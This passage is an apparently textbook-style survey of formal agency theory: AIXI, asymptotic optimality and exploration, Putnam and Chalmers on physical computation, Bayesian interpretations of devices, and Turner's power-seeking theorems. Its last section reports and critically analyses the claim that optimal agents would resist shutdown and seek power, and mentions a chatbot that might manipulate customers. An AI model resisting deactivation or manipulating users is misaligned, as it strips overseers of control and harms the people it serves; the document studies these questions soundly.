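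One attempt was to rank machines by how easily they simulate each other, but the ranking it needed does not exist. Another idea is to require that the new language and a reference language can each run the other's programs with only a short translator. This would exclude a dogmatic prior for a policy that takes a million bits to describe, but not one for lying motionless, because that policy takes few bits to describe and adding a threat with 100 times the weight of everything else makes the old programs only about seven bits longer. Leike and Hutter point out that we would also have to choose the reference language.

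*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) suggests looking for languages that make the score symmetric. One simple way is to let the first bit of each program decide whether to reverse the rewards, turning 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. Every environment then has the same weight as its reversed copy. Any system that ignores its rewards, such as the rock, the random policy or an ordinary thermostat, gets opposite results in the two, so it scores exactly 1/2 if no environment ever stops. The symmetry doesn't settle how to rank systems that respond to rewards, because a language can still favor one way of responding over another.

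*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) adds that, for any such solution to work, the class of suitable machines must not allow arbitrary weights. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) presents AIXI as the upper limit of the Legg–Hutter score and identifies the main difficulty as the fact that neither is computable. But unlimited computing power wouldn't help us choose a machine. Leike and Hutter seem right to conclude that AIXI may still serve as a standard for AI, but only relative to a chosen machine.

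### Criteria that some policies fail

AIXI has a more substantial merit in smaller classes of environments. A policy is self-optimizing for a class if its value approaches the best possible value in every environment in the class. Hutter proved that if any policy is self-optimizing for a class, AIXI is too. No policy is self-optimizing for the class of all computable environments, so the result gives no guarantee for that class.

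Asymptotic optimality is a similar criterion that some agents can meet for all computable environments. At each step, we compare the agent's expected future reward with the best it could still get from its current position. The difference must shrink toward zero in every environment in the class.

- Strong asymptotic optimality requires the gap itself to approach zero with probability 1.
- Asymptotic optimality in mean requires the expected gap to approach zero.
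- Weak asymptotic optimality requires the average of the gap over all steps so far to approach zero, with probability 1.

A rock fails all three, because in some environments moving always brings a reward of 1 and lying still brings 0. A random policy fails in the same environments, since it gets only half the reward forever. Laurent Orseau proved that AIXI fails too.

Asymptotic optimality criteria rule out some policies, but they don't rule out any finite record of behavior. An agent that does nothing for a million steps and then starts to learn can still meet them, so observing a system for a finite time can't refute the claim that it is asymptotically optimal.

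An example shows what the criteria demand. A door at the end of a long corridor unlocks at some unknown time, and the agent can find out whether it is unlocked only by walking to it. If the agent ever stops checking, the door may unlock afterwards, and the agent will never reach what is behind it. An asymptotically optimal agent therefore has to keep checking, though it can do so less and less often.

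Three agents meet the criteria by exploring in different ways. BayesExp explores whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, which falls over time. Thompson sampling picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were real, and then picks again. Evidence never reduces the real environment's probability to zero, so Thompson sampling keeps picking it from time to time. Inq explores at random, with a higher probability when it expects to learn more.

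| Criterion | Agent that meets it | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Weak asymptotic optimality | BayesExp | Only a finite amount of information to gain about which environment is real |
| Asymptotic optimality in mean | Thompson sampling | The real environment has some weight at the start |
| Strong asymptotic optimality | Inq | Later rewards count less by a constant factor per step, or similar |
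| Sublinear regret | Thompson sampling | The agent can recover from any mistake, plus minor conditions on how later rewards count |

In 2015 Leike and Hutter listed strong asymptotic optimality as impossible, citing an earlier proof. But that proof covers only deterministic policies, and the agent Inq achieves strong asymptotic optimality by acting partly at random.

Regret, in the last row, is the difference between the best policy's total reward and the agent's. It is sublinear if the average regret per step approaches zero. No agent can guarantee this in every environment. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors and can't go back. One door leads to a reward of 1 at every step, the other to 0. After 1,000 steps, an agent that chose the wrong door has a regret of 1,000. Choosing by coin toss gives a regret of 500 on average, whichever door is right, and any other rule gives a higher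 average in one of the two cases.

Asymptotic optimality ignores this loss. Once the agent has gone through the wrong door, nothing it does makes a difference, so its gap is zero. Leike shows that asymptotic optimality does imply sublinear regret if environments always allow recovery from mistakes. This makes the claim much stronger, but only for those environments.

In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) prove a slightly weaker result for AIQI, an agent that never builds a model of its environment. AIQI predicts how much reward each action will bring, given how it usually behaves. It takes the action with the highest prediction, except for a small fixed share of the time, when it acts at random. They prove that its gap eventually stays below any tolerance we choose in advance. This doesn't conflict with the theorem by Richens and colleagues, since a policy can contain information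 about an environment without a separate model of it.

The result requires that one of the hypotheses AIQI considers correctly predict AIQI's future rewards, a condition Kim and Lee call a grain of truth. This condition is hard to meet because those rewards depend on AIQI's own predictions, but an idealized device called a reflective oracle can supply suitable hypotheses. The same proof method works for Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that also predicts its own behavior, if it takes some random actions.

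### Exploring until something breaks

Constant exploration is risky. For a tolerance of 0.1, with each reward counting for 90% of the previous one, Kim and Lee's proof allows at most one random action in 1,000. Suppose that at every step one of the agent's two actions is fatal, and the agent takes it only when acting at random. At that maximum rate, the agent has a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying at each step and less than a 1% chance of surviving 10,000 steps.

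In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that an asymptotically optimal agent in a dangerous world almost certainly ends up destroyed or incapacitated, however carefully it explores. They assume that the real world offers no way to get nearly maximal rewards forever.

The proof depends on showing that such an agent has to try everything. Suppose it has pressed a certain button three times and never presses it again, although it often could. Another computable environment is the same until the fourth press, which brings maximal rewards forever. The agent sees the same things in both environments, so it doesn't press the button again in the second one either, and it falls short of the best possible value forever. To be strongly asymptotically optimal, it therefore has to keep pressing the button. The same argument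 applies to any computable series of actions that it repeatedly has a chance to carry out.

If each press of the button has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 1,000 presses is about 0.004%, and that chance keeps falling with more presses. One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He was never willing to test this, but it bothered him that he might be missing out.

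Under the theorem, any event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent never again gets a recognizable opportunity with at least some fixed chance of causing it. An agent that has made itself permanently safe from destruction therefore also counts as "incapacitated". Cohen and colleagues reply that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability to act before it could no longer destroy itself. That is plausible for a robot, but they accept that it isn't true of a chess program.

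An example from Cohen and colleagues makes AIXI's failure to be asymptotically optimal look more sensible. An agent has two options, which we can think of as levers. One always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, though it may never switch. The agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the lever never switches, and a 25% chance that it gives 1 from the start. Trying the second lever immediately has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for ignoring it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, its estimate of the chance that the lever will ever give a reward falls to about 1%. Trying again then has an expected value of at most 0.46, so an agent that maximizes expected reward gives up. If the lever switches at step 200, the agent gets half the reward it could from then on, but giving up was still a reasonable decision.

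### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues also propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves all exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn from letting the mentor choose an action, the more likely it is to ask. They prove that the probability of asking falls to zero, and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor. The proof assumes that Mentee gives some initial weight to the real environment and to the mentor's actual policy. Mentee could still destroy itself by mistake while acting on its own beliefs, so the proof doesn't guarantee safety.

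They tested Mentee in a simulated 10-by-10 grid with walls, places that dispensed rewards, and traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee got a higher average reward than BayesExp, Inq, Thompson sampling and the mentor itself, while asking for help on about 7% of steps. The other three learning agents explored until they fell into traps. The experiment is a fair illustration of the theorem but not a fair comparison of the agents, since only Mentee could ask a mentor who knew where the traps were.

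How much the guarantee excludes depends on the mentor. If the mentor is a pilot, the guarantee excludes a rock and any agent that keeps flying worse than the pilot. If the mentor always lies still, a rock meets the guarantee without ever asking for help.

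## The claim that a physical system carries out a given computation

When researchers look inside a robot for a planner or a world model, they are usually looking for a computation. If we say the robot compares two plans, we mean some of its physical states stand for the plans and lead to other states in the way the comparison requires. Many claims about beliefs and goals are also claims about computation. Such claims are informative only if a physical system carries out some computations and not others.

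In 1988, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that this claim has no content for a large class of computations. His theorem is that every ordinary open system realizes every finite automaton without inputs. An open system is one that its surroundings can affect, such as a rock. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a finite list of states and a rule that gives the next state. If it has no inputs, the next state depends only on the current one, as in a beacon that alternates between light and dark.

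Many people think that anything that carries out the right computation has a mind. Chalmers (1996) explains in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* that if a rock carries out every computation, then either the rock has a mind or these people are wrong. Putnam concluded that they were wrong. The philosopher John Searle argued similarly that, under the right interpretation, his wall runs the word processor WordStar.

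### A rock that alternates

Putnam assumes that an ordinary system is never in the same total physical state twice, because radiation from natural clocks keeps reaching it. Suppose a rock lies in the sun for four minutes, and we want it to realize an automaton that alternates between states A and B. We define A as "the first or third physical state" and B as "the second or fourth".

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
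|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature of the rock | 15° | 16° | 17° | 18° |
| State of the automaton | A | B | A | B |

Every A leads to B and every B to A, as the automaton requires. We could get any of the 16 possible sequences of four As and Bs in the same way. Putnam's own example has seven intervals, but the method works for any number and for any automaton without inputs.

The relabeling check shows what is wrong with this. Suppose the rock's temperature each minute can be 15, 16, 17 or 18 degrees, which gives 4⁴ = 256 possible series over four minutes. If we decide beforehand that 15 and 17 degrees count as A, and 16 and 18 as B, the claim that the rock will go through A, B, A, B excludes most of these series. The claim excludes fewer of them if we choose the labels afterwards.

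| How we choose the labels | Series that fit A, B, A, B | Series excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Beforehand, by temperature | 16 | 240 |
| Afterwards, by temperature | 84 | 172 |
| Afterwards, by total physical state | 256 | 0 |

In the second row, the claim still excludes a rock that stays at 15 degrees for two minutes, because the same temperature can't be both A and B. The last row removes this restriction. Something about the rock changes from one minute to the next, so we can always give its states different labels. We could excuse the traveler's round trip by redescribing outcomes in much the same way.

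Some critics object that "first or third physical state" isn't a natural state. Chalmers doubts that this objection helps, because nobody seems to have an objective way to separate natural states from unnatural ones. He looks for the flaw in the transitions between states instead.

### What would have happened otherwise

Chalmers requires that if the system were in a state labeled A, however it got there, it would go on to one labeled B. The rock fails, because at 15 degrees in the evening it would cool down instead of warming up. The rule must also hold for states that never occurred. If the automaton has a third state C that leads to A, some physical state has to count as C and lead to A. Putnam's labels cover only what the rock actually did, so they match only one run of the automaton, which computer scientists call a trace.

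This excludes the rock in the sun but not a watch with a dial. The watch counts minutes reliably, and the dial stays wherever we set it. We can label their combined states as follows.

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | A | B | A |

Whichever of these states we put the watch in, the next state has the right label. Chalmers proves that any system with a clock and a dial realizes every automaton without inputs, provided the clock never runs out of new states. He thinks most physical systems probably contain both, since marks on a rock can serve as a dial and radioactive decay can perhaps serve as a clock. An automaton without inputs goes through one fixed series of states, as a wind-up toy could, and he concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind.

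Adding inputs makes the claim much stronger. Suppose a lamp has a button that someone either presses or leaves alone each second, and each press turns the lamp on if it was off and off if it was on. If the lamp is off at the start, it is lit whenever the number of presses so far is odd, so it computes whether that number is odd or even. A device with two states and two possible inputs has four combinations of state and input, each of which can lead to either state. That makes 16 possible devices, and only one of them tracks odd and even, whichever state we call "odd".

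But suppose we attach to each device a roll of paper that records a 1 for every press and a 0 for every second without one. We can then label the whole device "odd" if the paper shows an odd number of 1s, and "even" otherwise. The label will be right after any input, so all 16 devices now pass.

Chalmers also compares two automata. One outputs 0 whatever number it receives. The other works out whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. Any device that does what the first automaton does, and also has a dial and a record of its inputs, realizes the second. More generally, any device with such a record and a dial realizes every automaton whose behavior it shares. Chalmers suspects that this result applies to Block's lookup table. If so, the requirement does little to distinguish a table from a planner with the same behavior.

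### States made of separate parts

Chalmers fixes this by requiring a state to consist of several parts, each in its own region of the physical system. He calls an automaton with such states a combinatorial-state automaton. Its rule gives the next condition of each part, which may depend on the current conditions of all the other parts.

For example, a two-digit binary counter cycles through 00, 01, 10 and 11. The right digit changes at every step, and the left digit changes whenever the right one is 1. If we treat each pair of digits as a single state, our watch can realize the counter. But if we treat the digits as separate parts, the system needs a region for each, and the left region must respond correctly even if we change the right one ourselves. The watch can't realize the counter in this sense because it has no such regions.

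Separate paper records of each part's own history aren't enough, because the parts couldn't respond to each other. Each part would have to copy the contents of every other part at each step. With three parts, the records would triple in length at each step, and after 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length. So something like Putnam's trick still works in principle, but no realistic system could use it. Chalmers regards even this possibility as a flaw and suggests requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, but he leaves the details open.

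The requirement may also exclude real computers. Many of them move data around in memory, so the location of a variable may change. Chalmers considers allowing such cases. But if we let an arbitrary rule decide which physical states count as "the left digit is 1", any realization of the single-state version would also realize the version with parts.

In *Combinatorial-State Automata and Models of Computation*, Brown objects that these automata can perform any computation in a single step and don't represent algorithms clearly. The rule for a part can be arbitrarily complicated, so one step could multiply two 1,000-digit numbers. A claim about an agent's parts therefore rules out a particular method of reaching decisions only if it also specifies what each part can do in one step.

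Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, instead defends a weaker version of Putnam's result, that over a finite period every open system realizes the trace of an automaton running a program. Chalmers admits that a related puzzle deserves a longer answer. Blocking a connection in a currently inactive part of a brain changes what the brain would do in other circumstances, but it seems odd that this could change what the person is experiencing now. The puzzle is serious for theories of consciousness but matters less for claims about agents, since a policy covers situations that never arise.

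A system may also carry out several computations at once. Suppose an electronic gate has two inputs, and its output voltage is high exactly when both input voltages are high. If "high" means 1, the gate computes "and". If "high" means 0, it computes "or". If we can choose the meaning separately for each of the three wires, the gate can count as any of 8 of the 16 possible two-input gates. No choice makes it a gate that outputs 1 exactly when its inputs differ, so the claim that it computes a given function still has content after relabeling.

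Chalmers accepts that one system can realize several automata, as a computer does when it runs two programs. Shagrir, a philosopher, argues that the available theories of implementation allow a system to realize several complex automata at once. If the right computation is enough for a mind, such a system might have several minds. So even a demanding account of computation may not uniquely determine what a system believes.

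### Causes and functions

Other accounts restrict the mapping according to why one state follows another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* describes the causal account, which requires each state to cause the next. On this account, the rock in the sun doesn't carry out the computation, because being at 15 degrees doesn't cause it to reach 16; the sun's heat does. But everything has some causal structure, so everything still performs some computation on this account.

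Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini proposed a stricter condition in 2024. We must be able to learn exactly as much about the course of the computation from each physical state as from its label. If we know the rock is at 17 degrees, we know this is the second A, which we can't learn from the label "A", so the rock fails. The paper roll seems to fail too, since it shows every earlier state of the computation as well as the current one. The lamp passes, because we learn no more from "lit" than from "odd".

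Matthias Scheutz argued in 1999 that, given standard notions of computation, accounts that match physical states to abstract ones can't overcome Putnam's theorem. He called for a different approach in his abstract, which *When Do Physical Systems Compute?* quotes.

On the mechanistic account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a system computes only if its parts have the function of processing something according to rules that could be implemented equally well in different materials. This excludes rocks and planetary systems, whose parts have no functions. It also allows for mistakes. If a broken calculator gives 5 for 2 + 2, it has failed to add, whereas on the causal account it has successfully computed something else. But we first have to decide what a part's function is, and people may disagree.

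We could also require that the states represent something. This would exclude most rocks, but explaining representation, and therefore belief, in terms of computation would then be circular.

### Limiting the work that the mapping does

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses a version of Putnam's argument about a waterfall. The laws of physics turn each possible initial state of the waterfall into a different final state. If we number the initial states from 1 to *n*, we can number the final states in any order we like. With the right numbering, each initial state stands for a chess position, and the final state it leads to stands for a good move in that position.

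Aaronson asks how we would use the waterfall to play chess. We would need one program to turn a chess position into an initial state of the water and another to read a move from the final state. He thinks it overwhelmingly likely that these programs would have to solve the chess problem themselves. He conjectures that for any chess program that consults a waterfall, there is an equally good one that doesn't and that needs similar time and memory. A real chess computer is different, because reading its screen is much easier than finding a good move.

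Computer scientists faced a similar problem when they tried to define the hardest of the problems that computers can solve reasonably fast. The hardest problems are meant to be those whose answers would let a program solve every other problem in the class. But if the program can be any fast program, every problem in the class meets this definition, because the program can ignore the answers it is given and do all the work itself. One common solution is to limit the program's memory to about the logarithm of the input's length, or roughly 20 bits for a million-digit input. Most computer scientists believe that this isn't enough memory to solve every problem in the class, though nobody has proved it.

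Aaronson concludes that the mapping must be too weak to solve the problem itself. This makes the claim about chess informative without a special list of natural states. But the limit depends on the computation. A mapping can compute whether the number of 1s on the paper roll is odd with only one bit of memory, so the limit on memory doesn't exclude the roll. We would need a stricter limit, such as allowing the mapping to read only the last ten digits. The lamp would still pass, because we only have to see whether it is lit.

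The same idea distinguishes a lookup table's behavior from its method. A table of chess moves plays chess, since finding the right entry is easy. To show that the table also searches through possible plans, someone would have to map its states to the steps of the search. The table stores only the final move, so the mapping would have to carry out those steps itself. A limit on the mapping can therefore exclude the table from counting as a search, even when its behavior is perfect.

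These arguments usually concern how time and memory grow as a problem gets larger. Strictly, they apply to chess on larger and larger boards, because perfect play on an ordinary board takes a fixed number of steps, perhaps 10⁶⁰. Aaronson replies elsewhere in the essay that, in his experience, such fixed numbers rarely make an argument about growth irrelevant.

### Beliefs that follow Bayes' rule

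A recent line of work concerns when a physical system has beliefs, rather than when it computes. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) starts with a machine that has internal states and receives inputs, and whose transitions may be random. An observer supplies a model of a hidden world, which gives the probabilities of the world's next state and the machine's next input. The observer also supplies an interpretation map, which assigns each machine state a belief, defined as a probability distribution over the hidden world's states.

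The map is consistent if the beliefs change according to Bayes' rule. Whenever the machine receives an input and changes state, the belief assigned to its new state must satisfy

belief in *h* now = earlier belief in "*h* and this input" ÷ earlier belief in "this input",

where *h* is any possible current state of the hidden world. This has to hold for every state and every input that the beliefs allow, so an observer can't just label one run after the fact. It is stricter than the rule for good regulators, which we used earlier to assign beliefs to a thermostat, because that rule allowed beliefs to become vaguer than the evidence justified.

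One of their examples is a counter that adds 1 for each head and subtracts 1 for each tail. We can interpret it as working out which of two coins someone is tossing. If the first coin lands heads two-thirds of the time and the second lands heads one-third of the time, each head doubles the odds that it's the first coin and each tail halves them. The table shows the counter's belief that the coin favors heads, assuming this belief is 50% when the count is zero. The second row uses different coins.

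| Chance of heads for the two coins | Counter at −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 or 1/3 | 33% | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| 3/4 or 1/4 | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |

Consistency excludes many other assignments. For example, no pair of coins fits beliefs of 50%, 67% and 90% at counts of 0, 1 and 2, because each head has to multiply the odds by the same factor. But both rows of the table are consistent, and nothing about the counter shows which is right. Virgo and colleagues accept this, though they allow that we might choose between them by asking what the designer intended or what evolution selected for.

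The counter also needn't be connected to a coin. The definition depends only on the machine, so the machine's beliefs can be consistent and completely wrong. This is reasonable, since people who reason well can have false beliefs. It also means a consistent interpretation doesn't show that the machine knows anything about its surroundings.

Some machines have only trivial interpretations, in which every state has the same belief. This is true of any machine that might move from any state to any other whatever the input, such as a device that changes state at random. When the machine receives an input that its current state's belief allows, Bayes' rule gives a single new belief. But the machine may now be in any of its states, so all of them must have that belief.

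The proof depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. If the coin counter has one chance in a trillion of jumping to an arbitrary number at each step, it too has only trivial interpretations. Taken strictly, the condition would exclude many real devices because they are slightly noisy. Virgo and colleagues expect similar conditions to exist for approximate reasoning, and those might solve this problem.

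On the other hand, some very simple devices have nontrivial interpretations. We can say that a light switch believes it is raining when the switch is up and dry when it is down. In our model, the weather never changes and nobody flips the switch. As long as the switch stays put, its belief stays the same, as Bayes' rule requires. If someone does flip it, that input is impossible under the model, so the definition allows any new belief. Virgo and colleagues mention that stricter conditions could force beliefs to remain meaningful after such inputs.

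Suppose a barometer draws the air pressure on a long roll of paper. For any weather model, we can map each record to the exact forecast that an ideal reasoner would make from it. Each new reading then changes the forecast according to Bayes' rule, so the barometer counts as an ideal forecaster for every weather model at once, even though the observer does all the forecasting. A limit like Aaronson's on how hard the map is to calculate would exclude this interpretation, but it might also exclude a real forecaster who stores evidence and works out its implications only when somebody asks.

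### Optimal actions for some decision problem

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) adds goals and actions. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a decision problem in which actions change a hidden state, observations give incomplete evidence about that state, and each combination of state and action has a reward. A system counts as solving the problem if its beliefs follow Bayes' rule and, in each of its own states, it outputs the best action given the belief it has in that state. Biehl and Virgo propose calling the system and the problem together an agent.

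One example uses a problem that Edward Sondik solved in 1978. The state of a device is a number from 0 to 1, which we interpret as the probability that a hidden world is in the first of two states. The device gives output 1 if the number is below 0.1188 and output 2 otherwise. If the number is 0 and the device receives input 1, the number changes to 0.25, as Bayes' rule requires, and the output changes to 2. A device that switched outputs at 0.5 instead would not solve Sondik's problem.

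The claim that a device solves a particular problem excludes a great deal, but the claim that it solves some problem excludes much less. The one-bit thermostat is an example. Suppose a customer wants either heat or no heat and changes their mind at random. In our model, a cold reading means that the customer now wants heat, and a warm reading means that they don't. The reward is 1 for giving the customer what they want and 0 otherwise. A normal thermostat then has the right belief after every reading and always takes the best action. For a thermostat that heats only after a warm reading, we reverse what the readings mean. For a device that always heats or never heats, we imagine a customer who always wants what it does. All four policies therefore solve some problem.

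The same construction works for any device with finitely many states and no randomness. The imaginary hidden world is a copy of the device, and the reward is 1 for whatever output the device gives in its current state. This resembles Shah's utility function for a rock, with a hidden world in place of a list of histories. The definition allows this because the hidden world and the rewards only have to exist in the interpretation. The device never receives the rewards. Biehl and Virgo point out that even a machine with no outputs can have an interpretation in which it influences the hidden world.

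Chance makes the claim harder to satisfy. If a device can jump from any state to any other whatever its input, all its states must correspond to the same belief. If it also gives different outputs in different states, those outputs must be equally good given that belief. A ban on such ties therefore excludes a device that does both. A rock still satisfies the claim because it has only one state and one output, but its model is as trivial as the doorstop's.

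Baltieri and colleagues say this work aims to find out what properties a system must have before we can claim that it has a Bayesian prior. The consistency condition gives a clear answer for a claim about a particular prior. The claim that a device solves some decision problem is equally informative only if we restrict the problems. We could fix the problem in advance, or we could test whether the interpretation predicts behavior better than a plain physical description, as statistical measures of agency do. We could also require the problem to take fewer bits to describe than the device. This would exclude the copied world, which is as complicated as the device. But it would also exclude the ordinary description of a thermostat as controlling a room, because a realistic model of the room takes far more bits than the thermostat.

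## The claim that most goals lead optimal agents to keep their options open

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some means, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, help with such a wide range of goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Researchers call this the instrumental convergence thesis. For example, a robot can't deliver parcels or water plants once someone has switched it off, so staying on helps with both goals.

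The thesis is false if it covers every possible goal, because a utility function that gives 1 to being switched off and 0 to everything else favors shutdown. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, instead count how many goals favor each option. They keep a list of rewards fixed and change which state carries which reward. They prove that in many environments, most of the resulting reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options open.

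### Four assignments out of six

Suppose a robot can shut down, or stay on and go to the kitchen or the garden. Wherever it ends up, it stays forever. It maximizes its long-run average reward, so only the reward of its final state matters. The rewards are 10, 5 and 0, and we can assign them to the three states in six ways.

| Shutdown | Kitchen | Garden | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | shut down |
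| 10 | 0 | 5 | shut down |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | stay on |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | stay on |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | stay on |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | stay on |

We can prove, without listing every case, that staying on is the best choice under more reward assignments than shutdown is. If shutdown has the highest reward in an assignment, swapping its reward with the kitchen's makes staying on the best choice, and so does swapping it with the garden's. Each assignment that favors shutdown therefore gives two that favor staying on, and no two swaps produce the same assignment.

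"Most" here means that, for every reward function, at least as many of its permutations strictly favor the larger set of options as strictly favor the smaller one. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, strengthened this result by showing that if the larger set contains *n* copies of the smaller one, at least *n* times as many permutations favor the larger set as favor the smaller one. If staying on gives our robot a choice of 1,000 final states and all rewards differ, shutdown is best in only one of every 1,001 permutations.

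The same count applies to any other single final state. For example, most permutations don't make it optimal to idle forever in one particular corner of the kitchen. Shutdown is different because the robot can't leave it, so a robot that wants to end up elsewhere has to avoid it completely. The argument also covers harmless behavior. Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal policies tend to avoid immediately breaking a vase, since that would reduce the available options.

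"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines the power of a state as the average, over many reward functions, of the best reward the agent can get from there. If each final state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the average is 1/2 for shutdown, 2/3 when the agent can choose between two final states, and 3/4 when it can choose among three. These averages depend on how the rewards are drawn, and if only shutdown ever carries a reward, shutdown has the most power. To avoid relying on one distribution, the paper also permutes the distribution and counts how often one state has more power than another.

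It isn't true by definition that optimal policies seek power. In one example, one state has a power of 3/4 and another has 2/3, but going to the first is optimal for only a third of reward functions. Power measures how well the agent can do on average across reward functions, so one state can have more power than another even when going there is the worse choice for most of them.

### Patience and choices that can't be undone

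The robot's choice matters because the robot can't go back. In the ring of three cities, a patient traveler can reach every city from every other, so all three cities have the same power. The traveler can stay in San Francisco for a day and still reach the other two. The theorem therefore implies little about environments where the agent can undo everything it does.

The agent also has to be patient. Suppose our robot must cross a hall to reach the kitchen or the garden, and the hall has its own reward. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to shutdown, the hall, the kitchen and the garden. If the robot maximizes only the next step's reward, it compares shutdown with the hall, and 12 assignments favor each. If it maximizes only the long-run average reward, the hall's reward doesn't matter, and 16 of the 24 assignments favor staying on. Turner and colleagues also prove a result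 that holds however much the agent discounts later rewards, but it requires symmetries that few environments have.

### The count depends on the description

Suppose the robot first shuts down or stays on, and then takes one of two actions at each of the next two steps. If it is on, one action lights a lamp and the other darkens it. If it is off, neither action has any effect and the robot sees nothing, but we still record which action its policy specifies. The number of possible outcomes depends on what the utility function can take into account.

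| Utility depends on | Outcomes after shutting down | Outcomes after staying on | Permutations that favor staying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final state | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Everything the robot sees | 1 | 4 | 4/5 |
| Everything it sees and does | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |

With ten further steps instead of two, the first row stays the same, the second has 1,024 outcomes against 1, and the third has 1,024 against 1,024. Turner accepts that the tendency disappears when goals can depend on the agent's own actions, which is the same freedom that let a utility function over histories fit a rock. Turner also accepts that optimal behavior for a typical goal of this kind would look like random twitching.

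The claim needs the assumption that agents care about states or observations rather than about the actions themselves. That excludes a dancer who cares about the steps, and a machine that follows a rule against lying whatever the consequences. We also have to decide which differences between states count. One critic gives the example of a customer-service chatbot whose state is the whole conversation so far, including any messages it sends after the customer has closed the browser. Every state then leads to equally many others, and all states have the same power. The critic thought a sufficiently capable chatbot might still have a reason to manipulate or hack the customer, which the calculation leaves out.

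Counting permutations of rewards over actions can give the opposite result from counting permutations over final states. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game, the player starts on a ladder and has five actions, one of which is to climb down. Turner and Tadepalli suppose that every other action would be fatal. Four-fifths of the permutations over actions then favor an action that kills the player, but most permutations over final states favor climbing down, because a living player can reach many more final states.

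### Random choosers and utility minimizers

Turner and Tadepalli require the decision-maker to be retargetable. It doesn't have to be optimal. In the simplest version of the condition, one fixed permutation of the decision-maker's goals turns every decision for the smaller set of options into a decision for the larger set. Counting how different decision-makers respond to the six assignments shows that this condition is very broad.

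| How the robot decides | More likely to stay on | Equally likely | More likely to shut down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest reward | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Picks the lowest reward | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Picks at random among rewards of at least 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Picks one of the three final states at random | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin between shutting down and staying on | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Always stays on | 6 | 0 | 0 |
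| Always shuts down | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Only the last robot violates the claim that at least as many assignments favor staying on. A robot that picks its final state at random satisfies the claim more fully than a perfect maximizer. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge this by calling the case trivial. The coin-tossing robot also passes, since none of its decisions favors shutdown. A rock passes if lying still counts as staying on and fails if it counts as shutdown. A lookup table that stores the maximizer's six choices passes too.

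"Seek power" is therefore a misleading description of what the condition guarantees. The condition doesn't imply that the system wants anything, or that it stays on because staying on is useful. To conclude that, we must also assume that the system chooses outcomes according to its goals, which rules out the random choosers and the two robots with fixed behavior. The utility minimizer still passes, which is reasonable because minimizing a utility function is the same as maximizing its negative.

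The claim does exclude some decision rules. A rule without randomness specifies one of two choices for each of the six assignments, so there are 64 possible rules. If at least as many assignments must lead to staying on as to shutting down, 22 of the 64 rules fail. If at least twice as many must lead to staying on, 42 fail. The assumption that the robot maximizes its reward leaves only one rule, so for a known maximizer the theorem adds no restriction, but it saves us from working out the best policy for each goal.

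One robot's response to shutdown can't confirm or refute a claim about most goals. Even if the claim is true, two of the six assignments lead the robot to accept shutdown. As with Popper's fair coin, we need many trials. An experimenter could train copies of the same robot on all six assignments, offer each copy the chance to shut down, and count how many accept. If four accept, the claim is false of that training method.

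Turner and Tadepalli treat retargetability as a property of the training method and power-seeking as a property of the trained policy. If a method's agents never learn to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, they stay there whatever the rewards outside, so we can't retarget the method. Suppose a better method trains agents to leave only if a sword outside is worth more than a key inside. If the key is worth more, swapping the two values makes the method produce an agent that leaves instead of one that stays. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable methods will generally be easier to retarget, because users want to train systems for many different tasks. This seems plausible, but we can't infer which tasks people will choose from the fact that they can train agents for many.

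### From a count to a probability

Turner and colleagues wrote in 2019 that optimal agents of this kind would generally stop people from deactivating them, if physically possible. They also wrote that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. The first statement is about most reward functions, but people often read it as a prediction about the systems that companies will build.

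That prediction requires an assumption about which goals are likely. If all six assignments are equally likely, the robot stays on with probability 2/3. If its designers give shutdown the highest reward nine times out of ten, it stays on with probability 1/10, although the count of six assignments is still correct. Turner and colleagues say in a footnote that some permutations may be more likely than others in practice. They later say that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

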